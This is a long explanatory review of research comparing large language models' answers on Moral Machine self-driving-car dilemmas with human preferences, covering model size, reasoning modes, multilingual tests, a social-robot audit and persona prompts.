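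Claude 3 Opus is as far from people's preferences as a coin-flipper would be, but its answers are not random. The group of Claude models that includes it differs from people by 0.7 on fitness, 0.6 on status, 0.6 on gender, 0.5 on pedestrians and 0.3 on species. Those five gaps give a distance of √1.55 ≈ 1.24, which is about equal to the full published distance, so Opus is probably fairly close to people on the remaining attributes.

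The distance of 2.0 for the two small Gemma 2 models is harder to explain. It corresponds to a sum of squares of about 4, and the models' preference for sparing the smaller group accounts for at most a third of that. Even a total preference for passengers would add only about 1.2, so the models must differ sharply from people on at least two other attributes.

### Proprietary and open models

Proprietary models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini have a median distance from people of 0.9, compared with 1.2 for open models, which anyone can download. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto find this difference statistically significant (p = 0.011). Half of the open models are about as far from people as the coin-flipper, or further.

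The difference disappears when the small models are excluded. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters have the same median as the proprietary models, 0.9, and a test finds no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.92). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto conclude that size matters more than who owns the model. Only about nine open models in the study are that large, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference, but the equal medians support their conclusion.

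Companies rarely disclose the size of proprietary models, so the two researchers measured the effect of size only on open models, of which the article lists 23. Larger models tend to answer more like people, but there are many exceptions (the rank correlation between size and distance is −0.54, p = 0.0076). Llama 3 8B has a distance of 0.8, close to that of models with almost nine times as many parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, has a distance of 1.6.

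Llama 3.2 is another apparent exception, since the version with one billion parameters is closer to people (a distance of 1.2) than the one with three billion (1.5). But a model that ignores the attributes would also score 1.2, so the smaller Llama may be closer only because its answers are nearer to random.

OpenAI's o1 models are also exceptions to the general trend. The smaller o1-mini, at 0.7, is closer to people than the full o1, even though o1-mini almost always favors the larger group.

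### Updates that moved models away from people

Among the open models, the answers of Google's smallest Gemma moved further from people's with each update. The distance was 1.1 for the first version with two billion parameters, 1.2 after its first update and 2.0 for the Gemma 2 version. Meta's models with seven or eight billion parameters improved from 1.1 in Llama 2 to 0.8 in Llama 3, which is clearly better than the coin-flipper, but Llama 3.1 was clearly worse than the coin-flipper at 1.6. At 70 billion parameters, the distance hardly changed across the same three versions (0.7, 0.7 and 0.8).

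The proprietary models changed less. GPT-3.5's answers were closest to people's in June 2023 and moved away afterwards. GPT-4's distance from human answers fell to 0.6 in January 2024 but was back at 0.8 in April, and its successor, GPT-4o, is even further away. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 in generation 3 to 0.9 in generation 3.5, then rose to 1.0 in October 2024, while Haiku's rose between the same two generations. The April 2024 preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a distance of 0.9, and some later Gemini versions were at 1.1.

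A change of 0.1 in distance from one step to the next in these series could be noise. With 10,000 dilemmas, the margin of error on a distance should be roughly 0.05, about the same as on a single AMCE, and rounding adds as much again. The jumps in Gemma and Llama 3.1 are far too large to be noise.

It is unclear why updates have such uneven effects. Companies revise models to make them more useful, accurate or safe, and there is no sign that they check the revisions against the Moral Machine averages.

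### The 2026 scaling study

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto examined whether the effect of size follows a regular curve. He tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A model whose extended reasoning can be switched on and off can count as two. The open models include Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, and the proprietary ones are GPT and Claude models. Where possible, he chose versions trained to follow instructions, because base models, which only continue a text, often give unusable answers.

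The rank correlation between size and distance is −0.73, stronger than in the earlier study. The curve that fits best is a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance from humans and S the number of parameters. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and the curve accounts for half of the variation between configurations (R² = 0.50).

Under this power law, making a model ten times as large always multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79, a cut of 21%. To halve the distance, the model has to be 2^(1/0.10) = 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as large. This factor is very sensitive to the exponent, and would be about 2,200 if the exponent were 0.09 and about 550 if it were 0.11. The largest configuration has about 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, so under the power law the distance falls by only a little more than half across the entire range of sizes.

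Models from one family share much of their design and training, so a few families could produce a misleading overall trend. Takemoto therefore fitted mixed-effects regressions, in which each family has its own starting level and slope. He grouped the models into DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and all others. He added the predictors one by one and tested whether each improved the fit.

| Predictors | Improvement on the row above | AIC | BIC |
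|---|---|---|---|
| Size | – | −126.6 | −112.7 |
| Size, release date | none (p = 0.76) | −124.7 | −108.5 |
| Size, release date, reasoning | p = 0.007 | −130.0 | −111.4 |
| Size, release date, reasoning, size × reasoning | p = 0.025 | −133.0 | −112.1 |

AIC and BIC both weigh the fit against the number of predictors, and lower values are better. The last row has the lowest AIC. BIC penalises extra predictors more heavily and is about equal for the first and last rows, though marginally lower for the first, which uses size alone. The evidence for an effect of reasoning is therefore weaker than the evidence for size. However, the last row also includes the release date, which raises its BIC by about four points and barely improves the fit.

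The effect of size persists in every row, with an exponent of about 0.10 in the first and 0.12 in the last. But five families is a small number for this method. The estimated correlation between the families' starting levels and their slopes is exactly −1, which is usually a sign that the data cannot support separate estimates of both.

Release date has no detectable effect once the regression includes size. In the last row, its coefficient on the logarithm of the distance is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.023. Models released a year later are therefore an estimated 8% further from people, but the 95% interval includes no change and, at most, a move about 3% closer per year. This result fits well with the 52-model study, where updates had mixed effects. Takemoto warns that 95% of the models date from 2024 and 2025, which leaves little time for a gradual trend to appear.

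### Whether this is a scaling law

A scaling law lets researchers predict a model's performance from its size before anyone builds it. Takemoto suggests that system designers could use his curve in a similar way, to weigh computing costs against closeness to human preferences, but the scatter around the curve makes this difficult. The residual standard deviation in the size-only regression is 0.095 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical model misses the curve by about as much as a tenfold increase in size would change the prediction (0.096). For a model with 70 billion parameters, the regression predicts a distance of 0.92 from human preferences. The range within one standard deviation runs from 0.74, which is as close as GPT-4, to 1.15, which is no closer than random choice.

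Takemoto also observes that results vary less among large models than among small ones, which he takes as a sign of more reliable judgement. He based this on looking at the chart, not on a statistical test.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. A logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size subtracts a fixed amount from the distance, has an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the power law. Linear and exponential curves fit much worse, with R² values of 0.16 and 0.19. The first two values are not strictly comparable, because the power law explains variation in the logarithm of the distance and the logarithmic curve explains variation in the distance itself. Both curves show diminishing returns, and they differ substantially only for models much larger than any in the sample, where the logarithmic curve would eventually reach zero, which the power law never would.

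OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the GPT and Claude models, so Takemoto uses estimates from a paper on detecting errors in clinical notes. Many large open models, such as DeepSeek V3, use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce, so their position on the curve depends heavily on whether they are ranked by total or active parameters.

A further difficulty concerns the small models. Converting the size-only regression back into distances, and taking the effect of extended reasoning from the full one, gives these values:

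| Parameters | Predicted distance from size alone | Cut in distance from extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 30% |
| 7 billion | 1.15 | 22% |
| 70 billion | 0.92 | 11% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | none |

The predicted distance crosses the coin-flip baseline between 5 and 16 billion parameters, depending on the human values used to calculate the baseline. Below that size, the typical model does worse than chance. Part of the curve may therefore reflect whether a model can follow a long description of two groups and use it to answer, rather than the model's moral preferences. A small model that loses track of who dies can have a distance near the baseline because it ignores the attributes, or above the baseline because of a response bias unrelated to ethics. The order and labels of the options may be one source of such bias, since Oh and Demberg found that they affect the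 answers.

Separating the two abilities would not require new experiments, because Takemoto has published the AMCEs of all 75 configurations. One could repeat the regression using only models with clearly non-zero preferences. One could also replace the distance with the angle between a model's nine AMCEs and the nine human ones, which ignores how strong the preferences are overall. If large models still did better, size would be improving the match with human priorities and not just the consistency of the answers.

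Memory could also play a part. The results of the original experiment are widely available in print, and a larger model is more likely to have learnt that people spare the young and the many. Takemoto argues that there are far too many combinations for models to have memorised the dilemmas, but a model could know the average preferences without having seen any of the test dilemmas.

Size does not predict every kind of moral performance. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) graded how models reason through moral problems and found that scaling laws did not predict the results. The two findings are compatible, since a model can pick the same side as most people without reasoning well about it. MINT Lab's review *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that medium-sized models sometimes beat larger ones on that benchmark.

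According to the same review, more capable models rely more on moral rules when two groups are equal in size, and more on the number of lives when the sizes differ. This could limit how closely large models match people. People favour the larger group in only about 75% of decisions, so a model that becomes stricter about numbers will at some point favour it more often than people do, as GPT-4 and o1-mini do.

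### Extended reasoning

Takemoto's full regression gives configurations with extended reasoning a shorter distance than others of the same size. The advantage depends on size:

change in log₁₀ D = −0.156 + 0.057 × log₁₀ S

with S in billions of parameters. At 7 billion, the right-hand side is about −0.108, and 10^(−0.108) ≈ 0.78, a cut of 22%. The two terms cancel at about 550 billion parameters, where reasoning no longer makes a difference. That crossing point is very uncertain. Raising the second coefficient by one standard error (0.025) moves it down to about 80 billion, and lowering it by as much moves it far beyond any model in the sample.

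Size matters less for models that reason. Their exponent is 0.120 − 0.057 = 0.063, so a tenfold increase in size cuts their distance by about 14%, compared with 24% for models that answer directly.

Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what extended reasoning provides. Small models may make elementary mistakes, such as misjudging which group is larger, that writing out the facts of the dilemma helps them correct. Large models may have fewer such mistakes to correct. If so, reasoning should change the AMCE for number most in small models and have little effect on weak preferences, such as gender. The regression cannot test this because it uses only the total distance.

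The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because some of the reasoning configurations are separate models with their own training. The cleanest evidence would come from taking the models that Takemoto ran in both modes and comparing each one's answers to the same 5,000 dilemmas.

### Reasoning in models of 2026

The models in the scaling study date from 2023 to 2025. The closest test of later models uses different dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models available in April 2026 on 100 moral scenarios, with extended reasoning on and with it off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). Fifteen of the scenarios were trolley problems, including one about an autonomous vehicle, and the rest covered topics such as loyalty, fairness and gene editing. Madur asked each question three times in each mode and took the majority verdict.

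| Model | Verdicts that changed with reasoning | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

A token is a word or part of a word, so Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two. Its near-zero rate of change is therefore little evidence of what longer reasoning would do. But length alone does not explain how often verdicts change, because Gemini wrote far more than GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts.

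Takemoto's coefficients suggest that the changes should be small in large models. For a model with 397 billion parameters, like Qwen3.5, they give reasoning an advantage of less than 2%. But Madur didn't compare the models' verdicts with human answers, so the changes could have moved them closer to those answers or further away.

One of Madur's results suggests that reasoning can make a model's verdicts depend less on personal details. Ten of the base scenarios appeared in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's age, race or occupation. Turning reasoning on reduced the number of sets with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. These numbers are tiny, but if the tendency holds for crash dilemmas, reasoning would weaken a model's preferences about age and social status. That would increase its distance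 from humans, who do have such preferences. A model with an AMCE of zero for both would have a distance of at least √(0.49² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.57, even if it matched people on everything else.

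## Tests across languages and countries

The experiments described so far used English and compared each model with the worldwide human average. Three further studies tested models in other languages. Their results show that a model's choices change with the language, probably by more than people's choices differ between countries. These changes mostly don't match the known differences between human populations.

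### One set of dilemmas in 107 languages

The broadest test is MultiTP, which Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English and translated them into 106 other languages with Google Translate. Each dilemma appears twice in each language, with the order of the two groups swapped, which gives 460 × 107 × 2 = 98,440 prompts. They gave the prompts to 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen. The temperature was zero, so each model gave its most likely answer.

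These dilemmas are much simpler than the original ones and average 47 words in English. Each one describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and lists two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man. It then starts the answer with a sentence that breaks off after "it should save", and the model completes it. There are no traffic lights, passengers or swerves, so the test covers only the six attributes that describe the characters.

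For each of six attributes, Jin and colleagues record the share of dilemmas in which the model spares the side that people usually favour, rather than calculating an AMCE. Their misalignment score, like Takemoto's, is a straight-line distance, but it compares the model's six shares with the human six. It ranges from 0 to √6 ≈ 2.45. A gap between two shares is half the gap between the corresponding AMCEs, so these scores look smaller than the distances in earlier sections.

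A model's overall score is the average of its scores in the individual languages, weighted by how many people speak each one, so Chinese counts far more than Icelandic. The weights apply only to the misalignment scores, not to the human data. Jin and colleagues also draw a world map by averaging the scores of the languages spoken in each country. Countries that share a language therefore share the model's answers in that language. The list of languages by country is rough in places. For example, it gives English as the only language of Rwanda, where most people speak Kinyarwanda.

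| Model | Misalignment | Spread across languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 14.9 |
| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 15.8 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 1.08 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.17 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.45 | 18.1 |

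Jin and colleagues conclude that few models come close to human preferences. None of the 19 models comes closer than a respondent who decides which side to spare by flipping a coin. Measured against the worldwide human values, that respondent would score about 0.50, or 0.55 if the AMCE for number is 0.7.

Llama 3.1 70B's score comes partly from gender, since it spares women in 85% of dilemmas, compared with 55% for people. Its inconsistency between languages also worsens the published score, because the deviations in each language add to it. If the model's choices are averaged over all languages before being compared with the human shares, these deviations partly cancel out and the distance is only about 0.33.

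GPT-4o mini has the worst score, 1.45. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its choices, since it almost always picks the same side of an attribute and spares humans over animals every time. But a model that always sided with the human majority on all six attributes would score only about 0.81, so exaggerating human preferences can't by itself produce 1.45. Either GPT-4o mini reverses most of those preferences, or the score includes something else, such as the effect of refusals.

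Large models did better in the English experiments, but they don't consistently do better in this test. Llama 3.1 70B does better than its 8B version, but Qwen 2 gets worse from 7 billion parameters (0.77) to 72 billion (1.20), and Gemma 2 from 2 billion (0.96) to 27 billion (1.17). One possible reason is that a small model can easily follow a prompt that names two groups and asks whom to save. Large models would then no longer benefit from understanding a complicated crash, while any tendency to take preferences to extremes would still worsen their scores.

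### Why less widely spoken languages fare no worse

Jin and colleagues use a standard deviation to measure how much a model's preferences vary between languages, and it ranges from 14.7 to 24.7 percentage points. Their formula seems to combine all six attributes, in which case the standard deviation on a single attribute is typically 6 to 10 points (the total divided by √6). People's preferences vary less between countries. On each of these attributes, the averages of 130 countries all lie within a band 10 to 20 points wide, which suggests a standard deviation of only a few points.

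Languages in which a model gives similar answers don't group by culture. Jin and colleagues clustered the languages into four groups by Llama 3.1 70B's choices. English is in the same group as Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and German is with Bengali and Turkish. In a third group, which includes Georgian, Yoruba and Dutch, the model spares animals more often than in the other groups. GPT-4's choices produce different groups, with Chinese alongside German and French, and Spanish in a tiny group with Latin, Cebuano and Tajik. If the models had learned the moral preferences of each language's speakers, the two sets of groups should be more alike.

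Jin and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a language's misalignment and its number of speakers, with values between −0.07 and 0.09 for every model. They used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of text available to train on. They had expected less misalignment in languages with more text, because many researchers have found that language models work best in these "high-resource" languages.

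Llama 3.1 70B's scores differ greatly among both widely and less widely spoken languages, so the number of people who speak a language is almost no help in predicting whether the model will score low or high. It scores 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, an average of 0.54. In six less widely spoken languages, its scores range from 0.37 in Luxembourgish to 0.59 in Catalan, with an average of 0.53.

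These results do not show that the models work equally well in all these languages. The number of speakers is a poor measure of a language's resources, since Dutch has far fewer speakers than Bengali but much more text online. The misalignment score is also a poor test of understanding. A model that didn't understand a language at all and answered at random would score 0.50 to 0.55 in it, which is as good as the best models' overall scores and far better than GPT-4o mini's.

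Misunderstanding a dilemma could bring a model's answers closer to people's. In three of Llama 3.1 70B's four language groups, it always spares humans over animals, whereas people do so in 80% of decisions. The remaining group, where it spares animals more often, contains many languages with little text online, such as Amharic, Hausa, Maori and Somali. If the model sometimes loses track of the dilemma in these languages, its errors would lower the share of decisions in which it spares humans from 100% towards people's 80%. Jin and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could do so by asking the model simple questions about each dilemma, such as which group is larger, and comparing error rates between languages.

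Translation is another possible source of differences. Jin and colleagues paid online workers to rate translations on a five-point scale and received 169 responses covering 44 languages. Nearly nine in ten languages averaged at least 3, which meant the translation conveyed a substantial part of the original. But the ratings are noisy, since 11 of the 44 languages had only one rater, including Polish, which scored 2.3, and English itself scored only 4.5. The paid workers did not rate the other languages, though the researchers reviewed some translations in major languages themselves and compared the English originals with versions translated back into English.

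### The original dilemmas in ten languages

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, by Karina Vida, Fabian Damken and Anne Lauscher, covers fewer languages but stays closer to the original experiment. The researchers used the Moral Machine website's own code to generate 500 sessions of 13 dilemmas, 6,500 in all, with all nine attributes. They presented the dilemmas in the website's ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They used the website's existing translations of the dilemma descriptions, and native speakers translated the instructions.

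They tried 12 models and kept seven. All three sizes of Llama 2 refused every dilemma, and the two larger versions of Falcon, a family of open models, almost never gave a usable answer. The seven were Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the smallest Falcon, and two sizes of MPT, another open family.

They measure the gap between models and people as the root mean squared error over the nine AMCEs. Multiplying this error by √9 = 3 gives the distance from humans used in earlier sections.

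| Model | Distance from humans | Mean absolute AMCE | Main preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.90 | 0.15 | humans, lawful pedestrians |
| MPT 30B, Falcon 7B, MPT 7B | 0.96 to 1.01 | 0.0 | none |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 0.06 | smaller group |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.18 | 0.10 | smaller group, lawful pedestrians |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.02 | 0.26 | smaller group, pets, lower status, passengers |

The three models in the second row answer more or less at random, so their distances show the result to expect from random answers in this study. Only Gemini does better. Llama 3 70B's preferences are almost as strong as people's, which have a mean absolute AMCE of 0.27, but several are the opposite of people's. Across the models, Vida and colleagues also found a slight preference for sparing men and a preference for sparing passengers over pedestrians, both contrary to the human results.

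Researchers compared models with cultures by grouping the languages into the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of the human study. No model reproduced those clusters. Some differences between languages have no human counterpart. GPT-3.5 strongly favours lawful pedestrians in Spanish, only marginally in the Western languages and not at all in the Eastern ones, although people's preference for the lawful is about equally strong in all three clusters. Llama 3 70B slightly favours older people in Spanish, whereas people in the Southern cluster have the strongest preference for the young.

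All four models with measurable preferences come closest to human preferences in the Eastern languages. Llama 3 70B, for example, has a distance of 1.7 in those languages, 2.1 in the Western languages and 2.2 in Spanish. The models' preferences are also weakest in the Eastern languages, where GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answer almost at random, so the smaller distances don't necessarily show a better cultural fit. Llama 3 70B gets closer to people mainly because the preferences it doesn't share with them are weaker there.

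The Southern results are the least reliable, because Spanish is the only language in that cluster and is also spoken in Spain, which belongs to the Western cluster. One table also lists all of Llama 3 8B's Spanish sessions as failed, which is hard to reconcile with the Southern preferences the article reports for that model.

### The conflict over Llama 3

According to Vida and colleagues, Llama 3 70B prefers to run over more people rather than fewer, and people rather than pets. In the 52-model study, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that the same model's choices were among the closest to those of humans, at a distance of 0.7. The difference between 0.7 and 2.0 is as large as that between some of the best models in that study and the very worst.

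MultiTP provides a third measurement, an average over its languages, which agrees with bin Ahmad and Takemoto wherever the two overlap.

| Attribute | bin Ahmad and Takemoto | Jin and colleagues | Vida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans, 75% to 80% | humans, 94% | pets |
| Number | larger group | larger group, 83% | smaller group |
| Social status | – | higher, 71% | lower |
| Gender | women | women, 91% | men, slightly |
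| Age | – | young, 77% | near neutral |
| Fitness | – | fit, 69% | near neutral |
| Law | lawful, 75% | not tested | near neutral, slightly lawful in Eastern languages |
| Passenger or pedestrian | – | not tested | passengers |

Language can't be the main cause, because Llama 3 70B spares the smaller group and the pets in all three of Vida and colleagues' clusters. The prompts differ in several other ways:

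- **Question.** Bin Ahmad and Takemoto ask which case is "better for autonomous driving". Jin and colleagues ask whom the car should save. Vida and colleagues tell the model that it "must choose one of the two scenarios", without saying on what basis.
- **Role.** Only Vida and colleagues tell the model that it is the self-driving car.
- **Option text.** Bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the long descriptions from Takemoto's first study, which state both who dies and who is spared. Vida and colleagues used the website's own, less detailed descriptions. Jin and colleagues only name the two groups.
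- **Session.** Vida and colleagues present 13 dilemmas in one conversation, so the model can see its earlier answers. In the other two studies, the instruction or question comes with each dilemma.
- **Temperature.** Bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the default setting, and the other two teams used zero.

Vida and colleagues think that asking which case is "better" may have nudged Takemoto's models towards morally respectable answers, but they did not test this.

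A simpler possibility is that Llama 3 misread the task. Each scenario describes a crash, so choosing a scenario means choosing who dies. If the model interpreted "choose" as "choose whom to save", it would name the group to be spared, and the analysis would count that group as killed. In the example that Vida and colleagues print, one scenario kills a dog and the other kills an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat. Llama 3 picks the second, which is also the answer it would give if it favored the people and was choosing whom to save.

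No source tests this hypothesis, but it makes a prediction that the table can check. If a model misreads a share q of the dilemmas, regardless of what they are about, then

measured AMCE = (1 − 2q) × intended AMCE

Every preference changes sign if it misreads all or three quarters of them, but in the second case each preference also loses half its strength. In each case, all the attributes should change by the same factor.

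Species, number and status fit this prediction, but age, gender and law don't. Going by MultiTP, Llama 3 70B's intended AMCE for age is about 0.55, larger than its 0.42 for status. If misreading clearly reverses the preference on status, it should reverse the one on age at least as clearly, but Vida and colleagues found hardly any preference on age. The model's preference for women, with an AMCE of 0.83 in MultiTP, should become a strong preference for men, but they found only a slight one. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto's AMCE for law is 0.5, so the model should clearly favour jaywalkers, but it doesn't. A uniform misreading therefore can't be the whole explanation.

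The distance from humans does not show this mismatch. Llama 3 70B's distance is 2.0, and a respondent who did the exact opposite of the human average on every attribute would have a distance of about 2.1. Judged by distance alone, the model would seem to reverse human preferences on every attribute.

Misreading could still explain part of the result if it happens more in some kinds of dilemma than in others. The session format might also make a misreading persist, since the model can see its answer to the first dilemma and repeat the mistake. Vida and colleagues have published their raw results, so anyone can check this without new experiments. If Llama 3 misreads whole sessions, its choices in a session's two species dilemmas should match more often than chance would produce, with the humans saved in both dilemmas of some sessions and the pets in both dilemmas of others.

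Results for other models also suggest that the format matters. GPT-3.5 favours the larger group with Takemoto's prompt and the smaller one with Vida and colleagues' prompt. Llama 3.1 8B favours the smaller group with Takemoto's prompt (an AMCE of −0.3), but in MultiTP, where the question is simply whom to save, it spares the larger group in 78% of dilemmas. All seven Llama models in MultiTP spare the larger group in at least 73% of dilemmas.

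A direct test would give Llama 3 70B the same dilemmas in four versions. Each version would use either Takemoto's descriptions or the website's, and would ask the model to choose either the scenario that should happen or the group that should survive. Until someone runs this test, the reversal is best treated as a result of one prompt format, because with two other formats Llama 3 70B spares humans and larger groups, as people do.

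### Robots that choose whom to help first

The most recent comparison with individual countries concerns social robots, such as care companions and classroom assistants, instead of self-driving cars. Ng and Kasneci, who presented their audit at a conference in June 2026, asked language models that could control such robots whom a robot should help first. They compared the answers with Moral Machine data from the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, none of which was recent by then.

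The audit covers three attributes: number, age and social status. Each has one scenario in care, one in education and one in public services. In one, a robot can give dementia therapy to either three residents or one, and those who miss out risk severe distress. In another, a child and a grandparent both need an emotional companion overnight. In a third, a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both need a new ticket. Running the nine scenarios 100 times for each combination of four countries, four ways of prompting and four models gives 57,600 decisions.

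The robot decides who gets help first, and the people who wait usually suffer distress, lost time or a missed opportunity, rather than certain death as in the crash dilemmas. Each combination of attribute and setting also has only one scenario, whereas an AMCE averages over many random ones, so a result on age may reflect a detail of the story. In Chinese care scenarios, the models strongly favoured the younger person in 14 of 16 sets of answers, but they favoured the older person in 13 of 16 in Chinese service scenarios, where a young jobless adult and an older adult with chronic needs compete for access to welfare.

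Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that preferences about crashes may not carry over to robots, so they don't expect models to match the size of the human preferences, only their order across countries. The preference for sparing the larger group, for example, is strongest in the United States, followed by Mexico, China and Japan. A model follows this order if it helps the larger group most often in English for an American setting and least often in Japanese for a Japanese one.

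They score the order with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs of countries that the model puts in the human order, D is the number it puts in the opposite order, and T is the number of ties. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Across all 864 pairs, the value was 0.086, so pairs in the human order outnumbered reversed pairs by only about 74.

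| Model | τ | Results that don't separate the countries | Results with all 100 answers identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.315 | 11% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.069 | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 52% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 32% | 60% |

GPT-4o scores low largely because it applies rigid rules, particularly on number, where 83% of its results don't distinguish between the countries. DeepSeek R1 often distinguishes between countries but ranks them in the wrong order. The choice of model can matter more than the country. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first in 3% of decisions, while Gemini did so in 90%.

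Ng and Kasneci report that the models are almost twice as well calibrated for English and Spanish, where 31% and 32% of results count as calibrated, as for Chinese and Japanese (19% and 17%). A result counts only if it puts the country in the right order relative to the others and also favours the side that people favour in crashes. If only the order counts, the Western advantage disappears, and the figures are 39% for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan.

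The stricter count favours countries with strong human preferences. A model that always helps the larger group in English scores 100%, and if it scores even slightly lower in another language, it gets credit for ranking the United States first. Ng and Kasneci note this and call it rigid tracking. Rigid tracking accounts for about two thirds of the calibrated results in English and Spanish, and a little over half in Japanese.

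Ng and Kasneci also tried to improve the order through the prompt. Telling the model which country it was serving made no difference overall (τ stayed at 0.05), and also asking it to reason step by step lowered τ to −0.08. Only adding examples that described each country's tendencies clearly helped, raising τ to 0.32. Because Ng and Kasneci wrote these examples to match the human data, much of the gain may come from the models following a hint. With the examples, the share of results in the right order rose from 31% to 81% for status but fell from 46% to 25% for number, where the models' own tendency to save the larger group was strongest.

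The audit always pairs a country with its main language, so it can't show which of the two a model responds to. Ng and Kasneci suggest separating them by asking about the Chinese setting in English. The same approach would help with the Spanish results in the ten-language study, where a Spanish prompt could place the car in Mexico or in Spain.

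## Personas, further training and other crash-choice experiments

Telling a robot's language model which country it served did little to make its choices follow that country's preferences. Other researchers have tried stronger ways to change the answers. They have told models to answer as a particular kind of person, retrained a model on examples of selfish or moral reasoning, and altered the dilemmas.

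### Answering as someone else

Jiseon Kim, Jea Kwon and colleagues tested persona prompts in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They wrote two opposed personas for each of seven factors by which the human data can be split (age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture). They began prompts with a line such as "You are a progressive person" and then told the model to mirror that person's "knowledge and abilities".

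GPT-4o, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each answered the same 10,000 generated dilemmas with all nine attributes, once without a persona and once with each of the 14 personas, for a total of 450,000 prompts. Some of the persona groups are rough. The "older" personas start at age 32, and the Western nationalities include Brazilian, although the 2018 study placed Latin America in its Southern cluster.

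Kim and colleagues measure how far two opposed personas differ with the same straight-line distance as before, now taken between the nine AMCEs of one persona and the nine of the other. They also calculate it for the matching human groups. Politics makes the most difference among the models but little among people, whose largest gaps are between age groups and between men and women. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas are 0.48 apart, while most of its other pairs are much closer.

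Much of GPT-4o's political gap comes from social status. The conservative persona favours people of higher status and the progressive persona favours people of lower status. Human groups on both sides favour higher status. No single AMCE can differ by more than the total distance between the two personas, so their shares of decisions in favour of the executives differ by at most 24 percentage points.

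Kim and colleagues also compared each persona with the human group it imitates.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Older / younger | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.89 | 1.28 / 1.32 |
| Less / more educated | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 1.24 / 1.18 |
| Woman / man | 0.88 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 1.18 / 1.28 |
| High / low income | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.98 | 1.21 / 1.12 |
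| Conservative / progressive | 0.90 / 1.16 | 1.08 / 0.99 | 1.17 / 1.26 |
| Non-religious / very religious | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 1.30 / 1.31 |
| Western / Eastern | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 1.10 / 1.18 |

Giving GPT-4o a persona moved its choices further from people's in eight of 14 cases. With the progressive persona, its choices were about as far from those of human progressives as random choices would be. GPT-3.5's choices moved closer to people's with every persona except the conservative one.

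Part of GPT-3.5's improvement seems to come from having any persona at all, so it doesn't show that the model has learned what these groups think. On several attributes, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shifted in the same direction whichever persona they received, for example towards sparing pedestrians, fit people and people of higher status. Testing a neutral persona, such as "You are a person", would have measured that part of the effect. GPT-3.5's distance without a persona is also uncertain, because bin Ahmad and Takemoto found a distance of 0.7 for the same version, smaller than with all but one of the 14 personas here.

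Random error inflates the distances between personas, because a distance can't be negative. With 10,000 valid answers per persona, chance alone would put two identical personas roughly 0.1 apart, so GPT-4o's political gap is real. Llama 2's gaps are less certain, because it gave a valid answer to 67% of the dilemmas as a non-religious person but to only 6% as a very religious one. With so few answers, chance could produce a distance of about 0.3.

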